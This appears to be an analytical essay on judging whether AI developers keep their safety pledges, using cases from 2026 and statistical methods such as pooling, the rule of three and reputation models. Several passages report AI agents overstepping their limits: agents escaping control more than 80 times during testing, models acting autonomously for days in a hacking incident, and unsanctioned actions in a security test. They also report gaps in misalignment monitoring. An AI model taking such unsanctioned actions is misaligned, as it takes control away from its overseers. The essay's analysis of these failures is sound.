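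Astra was a costly test of OpenAI's promise to halt. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the company's latest models. Its largest planned run was still on hold. That run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

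Whether this counts as a halt depends on how strictly one reads the word, since OpenAI carried on with smaller training runs under tighter controls after the two weeks. The promise was also easier to keep than it sounds, because OpenAI only had to specify the safeguards to resume. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critical post on the Alignment Forum, singles out this condition. Another part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is stricter and requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides whether they do.

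Even so, this is probably the most favorable row in OpenAI's recent record. The company classified its flagship model at the level that imposed the heaviest duties, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The row carries less weight because the evidence is OpenAI's own account, and because the pause followed a very public embarrassment, when pressing ahead would also have hurt the company.

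The July incident also reopened the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI could hardly argue that they lacked long-range autonomy, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI conceded in August that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and major training runs and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Whether a hacking test counts as an internal deployment covered by the rule again depends on the rule's wording.

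### Missing and late documents

The Midas Project's September 2026 allegation about the missing risk tiers is easier to check. The tiers should cover cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI published none for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it had published assessments of the models under that framework. The Midas Project objects that the framework does not assess loss of control.

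In its reply, OpenAI explains how the two documents relate but doesn't give the tiers. If it assigned them internally, publishing them could settle much of the matter. The omission may matter more than most missing paperwork because OpenAI has committed to particular protections for each tier. A forecaster estimating how often releases lack the tiers would count three failures in three releases, but someone judging OpenAI's character would count closer to one, since a single decision about which framework to report under would explain all three.

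xAI has the plainest breach on the list. It had set itself a deadline of February 2025 for the safety framework that it promised at the Seoul summit. According to Gallagher, it published a draft that month which consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version six months late. Gallagher reports no explanation from xAI for the delay. Someone could argue that the draft met the deadline, but a framework made of placeholders gives nobody a rule to follow.

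### Is a revision a broken promise?

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky described pressure to find that the company's models had not crossed its thresholds. The pressure arose because, as Gallagher relays it, crossing them would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

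There is a good case for not calling this a breach. The policy had version numbers, so readers could see that Anthropic might revise it. Anthropic made the change openly and gave reasons, and Gallagher does not allege that a model had already triggered the pause. Karnofsky's reason also has some force. A rule that tempts staff to misread their own test results may leave a company less safe than a weaker rule that they apply honestly. If observers punish each revision as harshly as a breach, developers will promise less, or they will keep awkward rules and interpret them loosely, which critics accuse OpenAI of doing.

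The opposing argument is that a commitment to pause matters only when a developer has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic could always expect to have competitors. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that developers would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". If a company can withdraw a promise as soon as keeping it would hurt the business, people who relied on it had much less protection than they thought. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for strong action on AI risk, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

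Each argument is right for a different forecast. The revision should mostly be ignored when predicting whether Anthropic will follow the rules in force at its next release. It should count as nearly a full failure when predicting whether Anthropic will keep a promise that has become burdensome, because Anthropic's stated reasons were about the burden. A revision by another developer could deserve a different weight, depending on the details. A company that gives a year's notice, or replaces the promise with something equally strict, does less harm to the people who relied on it than one that rewrites a rule the week before it would apply.

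Revising commitments also makes a developer's later record look better than it should. Anthropic can no longer break its retired promise to pause, so an assessor who lists only current promises will see its rate of kept commitments rise. It is better to leave the retired promise in the record and keep noting when it would have applied. The same goes for OpenAI, which was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

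### Rulings and admissions

By early December 2026, no public ruling had settled any of these disputes. The nearest thing to one was a lawsuit against OpenAI by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in San Francisco on November 16, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

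The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. The cover page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53, so the case could end without resolving the question of the missing risk tiers.

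The attorney general's allegation may deserve only slightly more weight than a watchdog's. The state can demand documents, which would normally make the difference larger, but it complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. One new item is that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every case. Each of those cases could involve a kept or a broken commitment, but for now it is unknown which.

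Developers have also reported failings of their own. OpenAI volunteered the problem with its wording in February and the gaps in its monitoring in August, and Anthropic announced its fourth test incident after its first search had missed it. Such admissions make more candid companies look worse in the ledger. An assessor comparing two developers can use the column for who found each problem to calculate the totals twice, once with every row and once with only the breaches that an outsider could have found unaided. If a developer looks worse only when the self-reported rows are included, the gap may reflect candor rather than worse conduct.

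### What a compliance review would add

Many rows stay disputed or unknown because outsiders cannot see what happens inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that developers hire an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. The reviewer could read internal reports, interview staff and examine the monitoring systems. Such a review could establish whether Google ran further evaluations before it launched Deep Think, or whether OpenAI ever assigned the missing tiers.

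Disagreements about what a rule means are harder to settle this way, but it would help to use one of the methods Homewood and colleagues describe, in which the reviewer translates the framework into a list of specific controls and checks each one. Anyone who did that with OpenAI's framework in 2025 would have had to specify whether long-range autonomy was a condition for the misalignment safeguards, months before a release depended on the answer.

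Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve behavior as well as reveal it. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior managers. But reviews require fees and staff time, and a mistaken review could falsely reassure people. Reviewers can also leak or misuse what they learn. One study they cite found 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that originated with third parties. In another case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data that Capital One had stored there.

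The number of marks a review could change depends on what the company publishes about it. In the "minimalist" version that Homewood and colleagues outline, a large accounting firm looks at material such as public documents and organization charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. An assessor could not change any marks based on that announcement. In their most thorough version, experts in the field join the accountants and inspect the technical systems every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary of the findings. Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning reviews by 2025. The record should include those promises and note whether later versions of the policies retained them.

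A compliance review checks only whether a company followed its rules. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the rules are good enough to control the risk. Gallagher's criticism of Anthropic shows why the distinction matters. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher argues that a reviewer would probably find Anthropic compliant because the framework is so easy to comply with.

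### A sample ledger

The developer and all the entries in this ledger are invented. The "Costly?" column picks out the costly tests.

| Month | Promise that applied | What happened | Costly? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Publish a safety framework by the legal deadline | Published on time | No | Kept |
| February | Test model A before release | Test results predate the release | No | Kept |
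| February | Publish a safety report with model A | Published the same day | No | Kept |
| April | Retest model A after any major gain in ability | Developer says the gain was not major | Yes | Disputed |
| June | Test model B before release | Test results predate the release | No | Kept |
| June | Publish a safety report with model B | Published nine days late | No | Breached |
| June | Add safeguards to model B if it is high-risk | Developer says the rule did not apply | Yes | Disputed |
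| August | Review the framework once a year | Review published | No | Kept |
| September | Pause if a model crosses a danger threshold | Withdrawn before any model crossed it | Yes | Revised |
| October | Test model C before release | Test results predate the release | No | Kept |
| October | Add safeguards to model C if it is high-risk | Developer gives the same answer as in June | Yes | Disputed |
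| December | Limit staff access to model weights | No published evidence | No | Unknown |

Excluding the revised and unknown rows leaves ten occasions, of which six are recorded as kept, one as breached and three as disputed. The breach rate then depends mostly on how the disputed ones are counted.

| Each disputed row counts as | Breaches in ten | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 10% |
| Half | 2.5 | 25% |
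| One | 4 | 40% |

A rival with two undisputed breaches in ten would look worse than this developer if disputes count as zero, and better if they count as half or one. Counting a dispute as half assumes that the accusation is as likely to be right as wrong, and an assessor who has read the rules can usually make a better estimate. If the developer's reading of the safeguards rule is strained, the June and October rows might count as 0.8 each, and the April row, where the facts are less clear, as 0.3. The total would then be 2.9 breaches in ten.

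The June and October disputes also depend on the same policy sentence, so they will probably be resolved the same way. Counting each as 0.8 gives a reasonable average, but the true total for the pair is likely to be zero or two.

All six kept promises were easy to keep. Of the four occasions when keeping a promise was hard, three are disputed and one ended in a withdrawal. The developer's record on those occasions could therefore range from three kept out of three, if every dispute is resolved in its favor and the withdrawal doesn't count, to none out of four. Someone who needs to know how it will behave the next time a promise is hard to keep should start from those four rows and give the other eight very little weight.

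## Setting a starting estimate from comparable organisations

The invented developer in the ledger had faced only four occasions when a promise was hard to keep, and few real developers will have faced many more. Four occasions are too few to give a reliable rate. The usual remedy is to start with the rate among comparable organizations and adjust the estimate as the developer's own record grows. Those organizations are called the reference class, and their rate is the prior.

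Different classes give different priors. Ezra Hauer, an engineer who developed statistical methods for road safety, illustrates this with a driver called Smith in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"* (1990). Drivers in Ontario averaged 0.0606 accidents each in 1984, which is the best estimate for Smith if we know only that Smith had an Ontario license. If we learn that Smith was 22, the estimate rises to 0.0840, the average for that age. If we also learn that Smith was a man, it rises to 0.1152, nearly double the first figure, although nothing about Smith's driving has changed. Married men tend to have fewer accidents, but Ontario did not record who was married, so nobody could calculate the average for a married Smith.

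Philosophers call this the reference class problem and usually treat it as a difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek argues that the other main interpretations have their own versions of it, including the view that probability is a degree of belief. An assessor therefore can't escape the problem by calling the estimate a personal judgment. Hauer adds that any individual has some relevant trait that sets it apart from every available class. A developer's defenders can always name one, such as an unusual board.

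### Four candidate classes

Other frontier developers are the obvious first comparison because they build the same kind of system, make similar promises and face the same pressure to release. But there are few of them, and their records are short and hard to compare. Even the White House study, which scored every company on the same indicators, mostly measured disclosure.

Firms that join voluntary codes, such as the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, have similar incentives to AI developers. They promise to behave well, often under rules their own industry wrote, and usually risk little by falling short. They are therefore a good comparison for forecasting whether a developer will keep a promise that no law enforces, such as a promise to pause. They are a worse guide to whether a large developer will follow its safety framework, because California can now fine it for not doing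 so. Because joining a code is voluntary, the firms that join may be more careful than average or more in need of good publicity, and either would distort the comparison.

Airlines, chemical plants and other hazardous businesses have much longer records than AI developers, and regulators require many of them to report accidents. These records are most useful for forecasting incidents. The spread between firms may be a better guide than the accident rates themselves, because a rate per million flights has no obvious equivalent in model releases. If careless firms in several industries had about five times as many accidents as careful ones, it would be reasonable to expect a similar gap among AI developers, even without knowing their average incident rate.

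The developer's own record reflects things that no list of traits would capture, such as how its managers treat bad news. That record is also short, and the company may have changed a great deal since. Hauer has the same worry about Smith, who was a student in 1982 and had a job by 1984. Analysts who use the older accidents usually assume that the risk stayed the same, an assumption that Hauer says "lacks the virtue of being sensible".

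### Partial pooling

An assessor doesn't have to choose between the developer's record and the group's. Partial pooling uses both, pulling the developer's own rate toward the group average, and pulling harder when the record is small. One common version is the gamma-Poisson formula:

expected rate = (a + lapses) / (b + exposure)

- The expected rate is the new estimate of lapses per release.
- Lapses is the number that the developer has had.
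- Exposure is the number of releases in which it could have had them.
- a and b describe the group. Their ratio, a/b, is the group's average rate, and b sets how many releases it takes to move the estimate away from that average.

The name comes from two distributions. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each number of lapses when they occur independently at a steady rate, and the gamma distribution describes how that rate varies between developers. In effect, the assessor adds *a* lapses and *b* releases to the developer's own record.

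Suppose that a = 2 and b = 10, so that the group averages 0.2 lapses per release. These numbers are invented.

| Developer's record | Its own rate | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No releases yet | None | 2/10 | 0.20 |
| One lapse in one release | 1.00 | 3/11 | 0.27 |
| One lapse in five | 0.20 | 3/15 | 0.20 |
| Four lapses in five | 0.80 | 6/15 | 0.40 |
| No lapses in twenty | 0 | 2/30 | 0.07 |

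A developer that has a lapse at its only release has a 100% failure rate, but its estimate rises only from 0.20 to 0.27. The group average gets a weight of b/(b + exposure), which is 10/11 here, and the developer's own rate gets the other 1/11. After ten releases the two weights are equal. The developer with four lapses in five releases has had many more than an average developer would normally have by chance, so its estimate doubles to 0.40.

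These estimates are rates, but the forecasts are probabilities. An estimate of 0.20 lapses per release means about an 18% chance of at least one lapse at the next release. The probability is lower than the rate because some releases would have two or more lapses. An estimate of 0.40, after four lapses in five releases, means a chance of about 32%.

The values of a and b can come from the group's own records. Suppose that five developers have made ten releases each and have had 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 lapses. The average is 2 per ten releases, or 0.2 per release, and the counts have a variance of 4. Under the Poisson assumption, chance would produce a variance equal to the average, 2, even if all five developers were equally careful. The other 2 comes from real differences between the developers. Converted to rates per release, that is a variance of 2/10² = 0.02. Dividing the average rate by this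 variance gives b = 0.2/0.02 = 10, and then a = 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the developers had differed less, b would have been larger, and each one's own record would have counted for less.

There is good evidence that pulling estimates toward a group average reduces error overall. Bradley Efron and Carl Morris tried related methods on baseball batting averages and rates of the disease toxoplasmosis, among other examples. The average squared error was less than half of what they got by using each record unadjusted. But that is an average over many estimates, and an exceptionally good or bad developer will look more ordinary than it is until it has a long record. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case.

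### When the classes disagree

The assessor should choose the class before looking at the latest lapse, because it is otherwise too easy to find one that gives the answer you wanted. If several still seem reasonable, it is worth running the formula with each. Suppose that lapses average 0.20 per release among other developers, 0.40 among firms under voluntary codes and 0.05 in hazardous industries, with b = 10 in each case. (These figures are invented too, and assume that someone has found a way to express all three rates per release.)

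| Reference class | Starting estimate | After one lapse in five releases | After four lapses in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other frontier developers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Firms under voluntary codes | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Firms in hazardous industries | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The highest starting estimate is eight times the lowest. After twenty releases, the highest estimate is less than twice the lowest, because by then the estimates depend mostly on the developer's own record.

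The disagreement between classes often won't matter. A hospital that would cancel its contract only if the rate exceeded 0.35 can renew after five releases whichever class it prefers. If its limit is 0.25, the choice of class determines whether it renews, and the assessor should report the range. Someone who needs a single number can take a weighted average of the classes. Giving half the weight to other developers, 30% to voluntary codes and 20% to hazardous industries produces a starting estimate of 0.23. The assessor should then lower b, since not knowing which class is right is a reason to let the developer's own record count sooner.

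### Dangerous roads and last year's count

Road engineers have used this approach for decades. They call it empirical Bayes, "empirical" because the prior comes from data about the group. Elvik (2007) reviewed the research and concluded that the method was the state of the art for managing dangerous road sites. At the time, highway agencies in North America already used it widely, but it was still uncommon in Europe.

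A starting estimate from comparable organisations corrects a mistake that is easy to make when a record is short. The number of crashes at a road junction goes up and down by chance. If an agency picks out the junctions that had the most crashes last year, some will just have had bad luck and will probably have fewer crashes next year, even if the agency does nothing. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The agency can also overlook a dangerous junction that had a lucky year. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Appendix D. Regression to the Mean* shows a hypothetical site where the yearly count fluctuates while the five-year average settles at about 14. The Administration recommends averaging the latest three to five years, as long as conditions at the site have not changed much.

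Regression to the mean can have a large effect. Imagine 100 equally careful developers that each make five releases and average one lapse a year. In any given year, about eight of them will have three or more lapses by chance alone, with an average of 3.3. The next year, the same eight will average about one. Anybody who pressed them to reform in between would see their lapses fall by about 70% and might credit the reforms. *HSM Part C*, from the Texas transport department's manual, warns that regression to the mean can make a safety measure look more or less effective than it was.

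People are especially likely to make this mistake when judging AI developers. Hauer (2002), in *Estimating safety by the empirical bayes method*, explains that the correction matters when a site's accident history is connected with the reason for assessing it. People usually start asking whether an AI developer is trustworthy because something has just gone wrong there, so the period they look at first is likely to be worse than usual.

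### Why insurers count claims more than cost

Partial pooling helps set the price American employers pay for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers employees hurt at work. In most states, the National Council on Compensation Insurance (NCCI) sets a multiplier on an employer's premium by comparing its claims with those expected of an average employer with the same payroll in the same line of work. A new business with no record gets a multiplier of 1.00, just as a developer with no releases gets the group average. For other employers, the multiplier usually reflects three years of claims.

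*NCCI's Experience Rating Plan Manual for Workers Compensation and Employers Liability Insurance* (O'Brien, Mattei and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current rule. NCCI counts the part of each claim below a "split point" in full, and only a fraction of the part above it. In Texas, the split point has been $16,000 since July 2026, according to NCCI's *Advisory Loss Costs*. The fraction generally rises with the size of the employer, from 13% to 88%, and nothing above $113,500 on a single claim counts. States set their own figures. North Carolina's split point has been $25,500 since April 2025, according to the North Carolina Rate Bureau.

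An invented Texas employer has expected claims of $50,000, with 42% of that below the $16,000 split point. A single $100,000 claim counts as $26,920, which is the first $16,000 plus 13% of the other $84,000. Ten $10,000 claims count as the full $100,000. NCCI then adds a stabilizing amount, $57,660 for this employer, and divides the total by $82,430, the figure for an average record.

| Claims | Total cost | Premium multiplier |
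|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.70 |
| One of $100,000 | $100,000 | 1.03 |
| Ten of $10,000 | $100,000 | 1.91 |

The two employers with claims cost their insurer the same amount, but one pays 3% more than average and the other 91% more. (This assumes that the claims include lost wages, since NCCI counts purely medical claims at 30% of their cost.)

NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating* explains that whether an accident happens depends partly on how safe the workplace is, while its cost often depends on chance. The same fatal accident costs far more if the victim is in their 20s with a spouse and three children than if they are in their 50s with no dependents. Any of ten small accidents could also have been a large one. SAIF's *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?* says the cap exists because very large claims are generally poor predictors of future losses.

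Much of this carries over to AI developers. A model that gets into an outside company's systems may find nothing of value or may find patient records, and the developer was equally careless either way. A forecast of how often a developer will have lapses should therefore usually give more weight to the number of past lapses than to the damage done by the worst one. But an insurer that caps a large claim to set a fair premium still pays the whole claim, and someone worried about a catastrophe can't ignore the part above the cap. It is also far from clear that small lapses by AI developers predict large ones. A company that publishes its safety reports late may not be any more likely than others to lose control of a model.

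NCCI generally counts a claim whether or not the employer was at fault. An assessor should be less harsh with a developer when a widely used supplier was at fault. NCCI makes an exception for COVID-19 claims from December 2019 to June 2023, probably because those claims were weak evidence of how safe a workplace normally is. An assessor should make a milder version of that exception for the faulty test environments that Irregular supplied to both Anthropic and Meta.

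### What a clean record proves

A developer with no known lapses has an observed rate of zero, but zero should not be the forecast. In *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical bayes*, a study with a railway application, Quigley, Bedford and Walls (2007) call such estimates overly optimistic. Hauer gives the example of Smith, who had no accidents in 1984 but, like anyone who drives, still had some chance of one.

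By the rule of three, if a developer has had no lapses in n independent chances, then with 95% confidence its true lapse rate is below about 3/n. This is because a developer with a lapse rate of r has a probability of e^(−rn) of getting through n chances without a lapse, where e is about 2.718. That probability falls to 5% when r × n is about 3, and it is lower still at any higher rate.

After twenty clean releases, the upper limit on a developer's lapse rate is 0.15 per release, which is below the invented group average of 0.2. After five, the limit is 0.6, three times the average. A developer with the average rate would get through five releases without a lapse 37% of the time, but twenty only about 2% of the time. If a developer has passed three costly tests, the limit is one lapse per test, so its record rules out very little.

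In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test, models took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Two of the seven models were responsible for all 10. If the institute split the runs evenly, each of the other five models had about 17 runs, none with an unsanctioned action. By the rule of three, any of those five could still take such actions in up to about 17% of its runs, roughly twice the rate across the whole test. This test alone therefore doesn't show that the five are safe.

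Clean records are even weaker evidence against a small risk. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* compares two theories, one in which each new step carries a 2% risk of disaster and one in which it carries none. If both start at 50%, three safe steps lower the probability of the dangerous theory only to 48.5%. The essay also gives the example of a patient who takes 100 mg of an experimental drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, each time ignoring a doctor's warning and coming to no harm. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Each safe dose was evidence about that dose and smaller ones. The essay applies the same reasoning to AI, where each generation of models is more capable than the last, so a clean record with weaker models is limited evidence about the next generation.

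### How far to trust the starting estimate

With so few developers, a and b are unreliable. The method that gave b = 10 from five developers needs a very large group to work well, according to Hauer. If the worst of the five had had four lapses instead of five, the same calculation would have given b = 20, and the estimate for a different developer, with four lapses in five releases, would have been a quarter lower, at 0.30 instead of 0.40. Hauer's remedy is to fit a statistical model that predicts the average and the spread from an entity's traits, but that works for railway crossings because there are tens of thousands of them.

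AI developers hire each other's staff, use the same contractors and borrow from each other's safety frameworks. Their true rates may therefore not be independent draws from a common distribution, which Efron describes as the usual assumption behind these methods. Five developers with the same weakness may be closer to one observation than to five, and if they all fix it or all overlook it, the group average will be wrong for all of them.

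Their models also change quickly. The Federal Highway Administration advises waiting for conditions to settle at a site that has changed a lot, but conditions at an AI developer may never settle. Counting older releases for less partly solves this. Suppose a developer had no lapses in ten older releases and one in its latest two. With a = 2 and b = 10, counting every release equally gives an estimate of 3/22, or 0.14. Counting each older release as half gives 3/17, or 0.18, and ignoring them gives 3/12, or 0.25. No formula determines which weight to use, and the choice depends on how much of the old company remains, including its staff, its test procedures and the kind of model it builds.

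The calculation also counts every lapse equally, so a safety report published nine days late raises the estimate as much as a break-in that the developer hid. An assessor can count each kind of lapse separately, but that leaves even fewer cases in each count.

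## Calculating how far one lapse should move the estimate

The pooling formula raised the expected rate for a developer that had a lapse at its only release from 0.20 to 0.27 lapses per release. That increase seems about right if the lapse was a contractor leaving a network open, but many people would find it absurdly small if the company had released a model it had promised to hold back. People who argue about single incidents often have different kinds of lapse in mind, and a calculation that suits one kind can be badly wrong for another.

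### The case for moving very little

In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people should barely react to such events. His main example is whether COVID-19 leaked from a lab. Suppose that before the pandemic you thought it equally likely that lab leaks had a 33% or a 10% chance of causing a pandemic in any decade, so your overall forecast was about 21%. Learning that COVID was a lab leak should raise your confidence in the 33% theory from 50% to 76%, but it raises your forecast for the next decade only to 27.5%. Learning that it wasn't a leak lowers the forecast to about 20%. Alexander concludes that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID matters much less than people think.

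A hospital could reason the same way about its AI supplier. If one ordinary lapse is enough to make it cancel the contract, the risk was probably already close to the most the hospital would accept when it signed.

Alexander also roughly guesses that about 1,000 people in a community of 10,000 will have sexually harassed somebody at some point, and argues that a few of those cases are bound to be bad. A news story about one of them, even a bad one, is therefore almost no evidence about the community. Similarly, one failed test is almost no evidence about a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests a year, if observers already expected a few to go wrong.

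Large updates can also make people swing from one rule to its opposite. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, which had backed Sam Bankman-Fried before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Critics then told the movement to call out deceptive chief executives quickly, even without proof. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, the advice changed to never accusing one without proof. Someone who had fully adopted the first rule would have been badly prepared for the events at OpenAI.

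Alexander does think dramatic events matter for getting people to act together. Hollywood insiders already knew about sexual abuse in their industry, but the allegations against Harvey Weinstein showed each of them that others were ready to do something about it. A burst of criticism and new laws after an AI incident may likewise come from people who had been worried all along. An assessor who has already counted the incident shouldn't count the reaction as further evidence against the developer.

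The economist Bryan Caplan applies similar reasoning to friends in Bet On It's *Treat Them By Their Track Records*. Robin Hanson has been his friend for 25 years and has never wronged him. If Hanson did something bad today, Caplan would forgive him at once, because one bad act in 25 years would still put Hanson in the 99.9th percentile of people. But one rude remark from a stranger would probably end the acquaintance. In the pooling formula, too, a lapse moves the estimate less when there is more exposure behind it.

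Caplan considers whether Hanson might read this and take advantage of it, and dismisses the idea because Hanson is "not that kind of guy". But the opposing argument is about how such judgments of character can collapse.

### One act that gives a company away

Economists who study reputation often start from Reinhard Selten's puzzle about a chain store. The chain has a monopoly in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which costs both of them money. In the last town, a chain that cares only about profit will share, because there are no later rivals to frighten off. A fight in the second-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so the chain will share there too, and the same logic applies to every earlier town. This is puzzling because it seems obvious that the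 chain should fight early to frighten off later rivals.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that a rival who was certain of this reasoning would expect the chain to share the market even after watching it fight every previous rival. Past conduct helps predict future conduct only if observers are unsure what sort of company they are dealing with. Milgrom and Roberts define a reputation as what others believe about a player's unknown characteristics.

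*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small doubt of this kind. The chain is probably "weak", meaning that price wars cost it money, but it may be "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting and always fights. (The counterpart among AI developers would be a company that always keeps its promises, however much it loses by doing so.) A strong chain never gives in, so rivals who see the chain give in even once take this as proof that it is weak, and nothing it does afterwards changes their minds. The likelihood ratio is infinite, so no track record is long enough to outweigh the lapse.

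Part of this is an assumption. At some stages of the game, neither kind of chain is supposed to give in, so if one does, Bayes' rule can't determine what rivals should then believe. Kreps and Wilson have to choose that belief themselves. They call their choice "somewhat arbitrary", although under some other choices the strategies would no longer form an equilibrium.

Their model also has the awkward implication that good behavior can be uninformative. In one of their examples, rivals start out 10% sure that the chain is strong, and a rival gains as much from an unopposed entry as it loses in a price war. Until only four towns remain, even a weak chain would fight, because its reputation is worth more than the fight costs. Fighting in those earlier towns therefore leaves rivals' estimate at 10%. In the third town from the end, a weak chain fights only one time in three, so a fight there raises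 the estimate to 25%, and a surrender lowers it to zero.

An opportunistic AI developer might likewise keep promises against its short-term interest for years, as long as its reputation is worth more to it than what it would gain by breaking them. Those years would be weak evidence of how it will behave once that is no longer true. A better test would be whether it keeps its promises when it has a model so valuable that it expects to need its reputation much less afterwards.

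*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) shows that a patient company can do almost as well by building a reputation as it could by binding itself to its ideal policy, provided that observers think there is some chance, however small, that it always follows that policy. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), a survey of this research, uses the example of a firm that can make a high or a low effort for each customer. Suppose customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the firm always makes a high effort. That probability at least doubles each time they see high effort when they had thought low effort at least as likely. After six such surprises it is at least 64%, and from then on they will expect high effort.

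A few good acts can build a firm's reputation quickly if observers expected bad ones. But a firm that cares only about profit also has a reason to act well, and its reputation is a good guide to how it will act only while it expects to benefit from that reputation.

### Why the two sides disagree

A commenter on Bet On It answered Caplan with a passage from Adam Smith. Smith thought one generous act was poor evidence of a generous person, but that one vicious act by somebody of regular habits "greatly diminishes, and sometimes destroys altogether, our opinion of his virtue". Likelihood ratios explain the asymmetry. Bad people do good things fairly often, so a good act hardly distinguishes them from good people. But if good people almost never do a certain bad thing, seeing someone do it even once is strong evidence that they are not good.

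Alexander's update is small because a leak is only 3.3 times as likely under one of the two theories he chose as under the other. If you had instead been 90% sure that the chance of a lab-leak pandemic was 0.1% per decade, and had given the other 10% to the theory that it was 33%, your forecast would have started at 3.4%, and one leak would have raised it to 32%.

Astral Codex Ten acknowledges exceptions in which a single event should change your mind. One is an event that seemed extremely unlikely beforehand, such as finding out that King Charles is a lizardman. Another is your spouse cheating on you at the first opportunity. You should expect it to happen again, because you have learned something about your spouse that you couldn't have learned from the average rate of infidelity.

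Alexander and the reputation theorists therefore agree about how to update, but they start from different models of developers. The pooling formula is a rate model, in which every developer lapses at some rate and the rates vary smoothly across developers. Kreps and Wilson use a type model, in which a few distinct kinds of company behave very differently when a promise becomes expensive to keep.

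### The type model with numbers

This example uses invented numbers and assumes two types of developer. When keeping a promise requires a sacrifice, reliable developers break it 2% of the time, perhaps through confusion or a bad manager. Opportunistic developers break it 30% of the time, because they keep it only when they expect breaking it to hurt them more. An assessor starts out 80% sure that a given developer is reliable.

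A breach is 15 times as likely from an opportunistic developer as from a reliable one. The odds that the developer is reliable start at 4 to 1, and one breach divides them by 15, leaving odds of 4 to 15, a probability of about 21%. Each kept test multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.70, or 1.4. Ten kept tests multiply them by 1.4^10, or about 29, raising the probability from 80% to 99%.

| Record on costly tests | Probability that the developer is reliable | Chance that it breaches the next one |
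|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 8% |
| One breach | 21% | 24% |
| Ten kept | 99% | 2% |
| Ten kept, then one breach | 89% | 5% |
| Ten kept, then two breaches | 34% | 20% |

Caplan's advice that no single act should matter much when you know someone well suits the developer with ten kept tests and one breach. The assessor should still think it very probably reliable. The advice is harder to reconcile with the effect of a second breach, which cancels nearly all the benefit of the record.

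The 34% assumes that the two breaches came from separate decisions. If one decision explains both, the figure should be much closer to 89%.

A developer has to keep about eight hard promises to offset one breach, because 1.4^8 is roughly 15. Few AI developers can have been tested that many times, and keeping easy promises doesn't make up the difference. If both types of developer would keep easy promises equally often, breaking a single hard one still lowers the estimate from 80% to 21%, however many easy ones the developer kept first.

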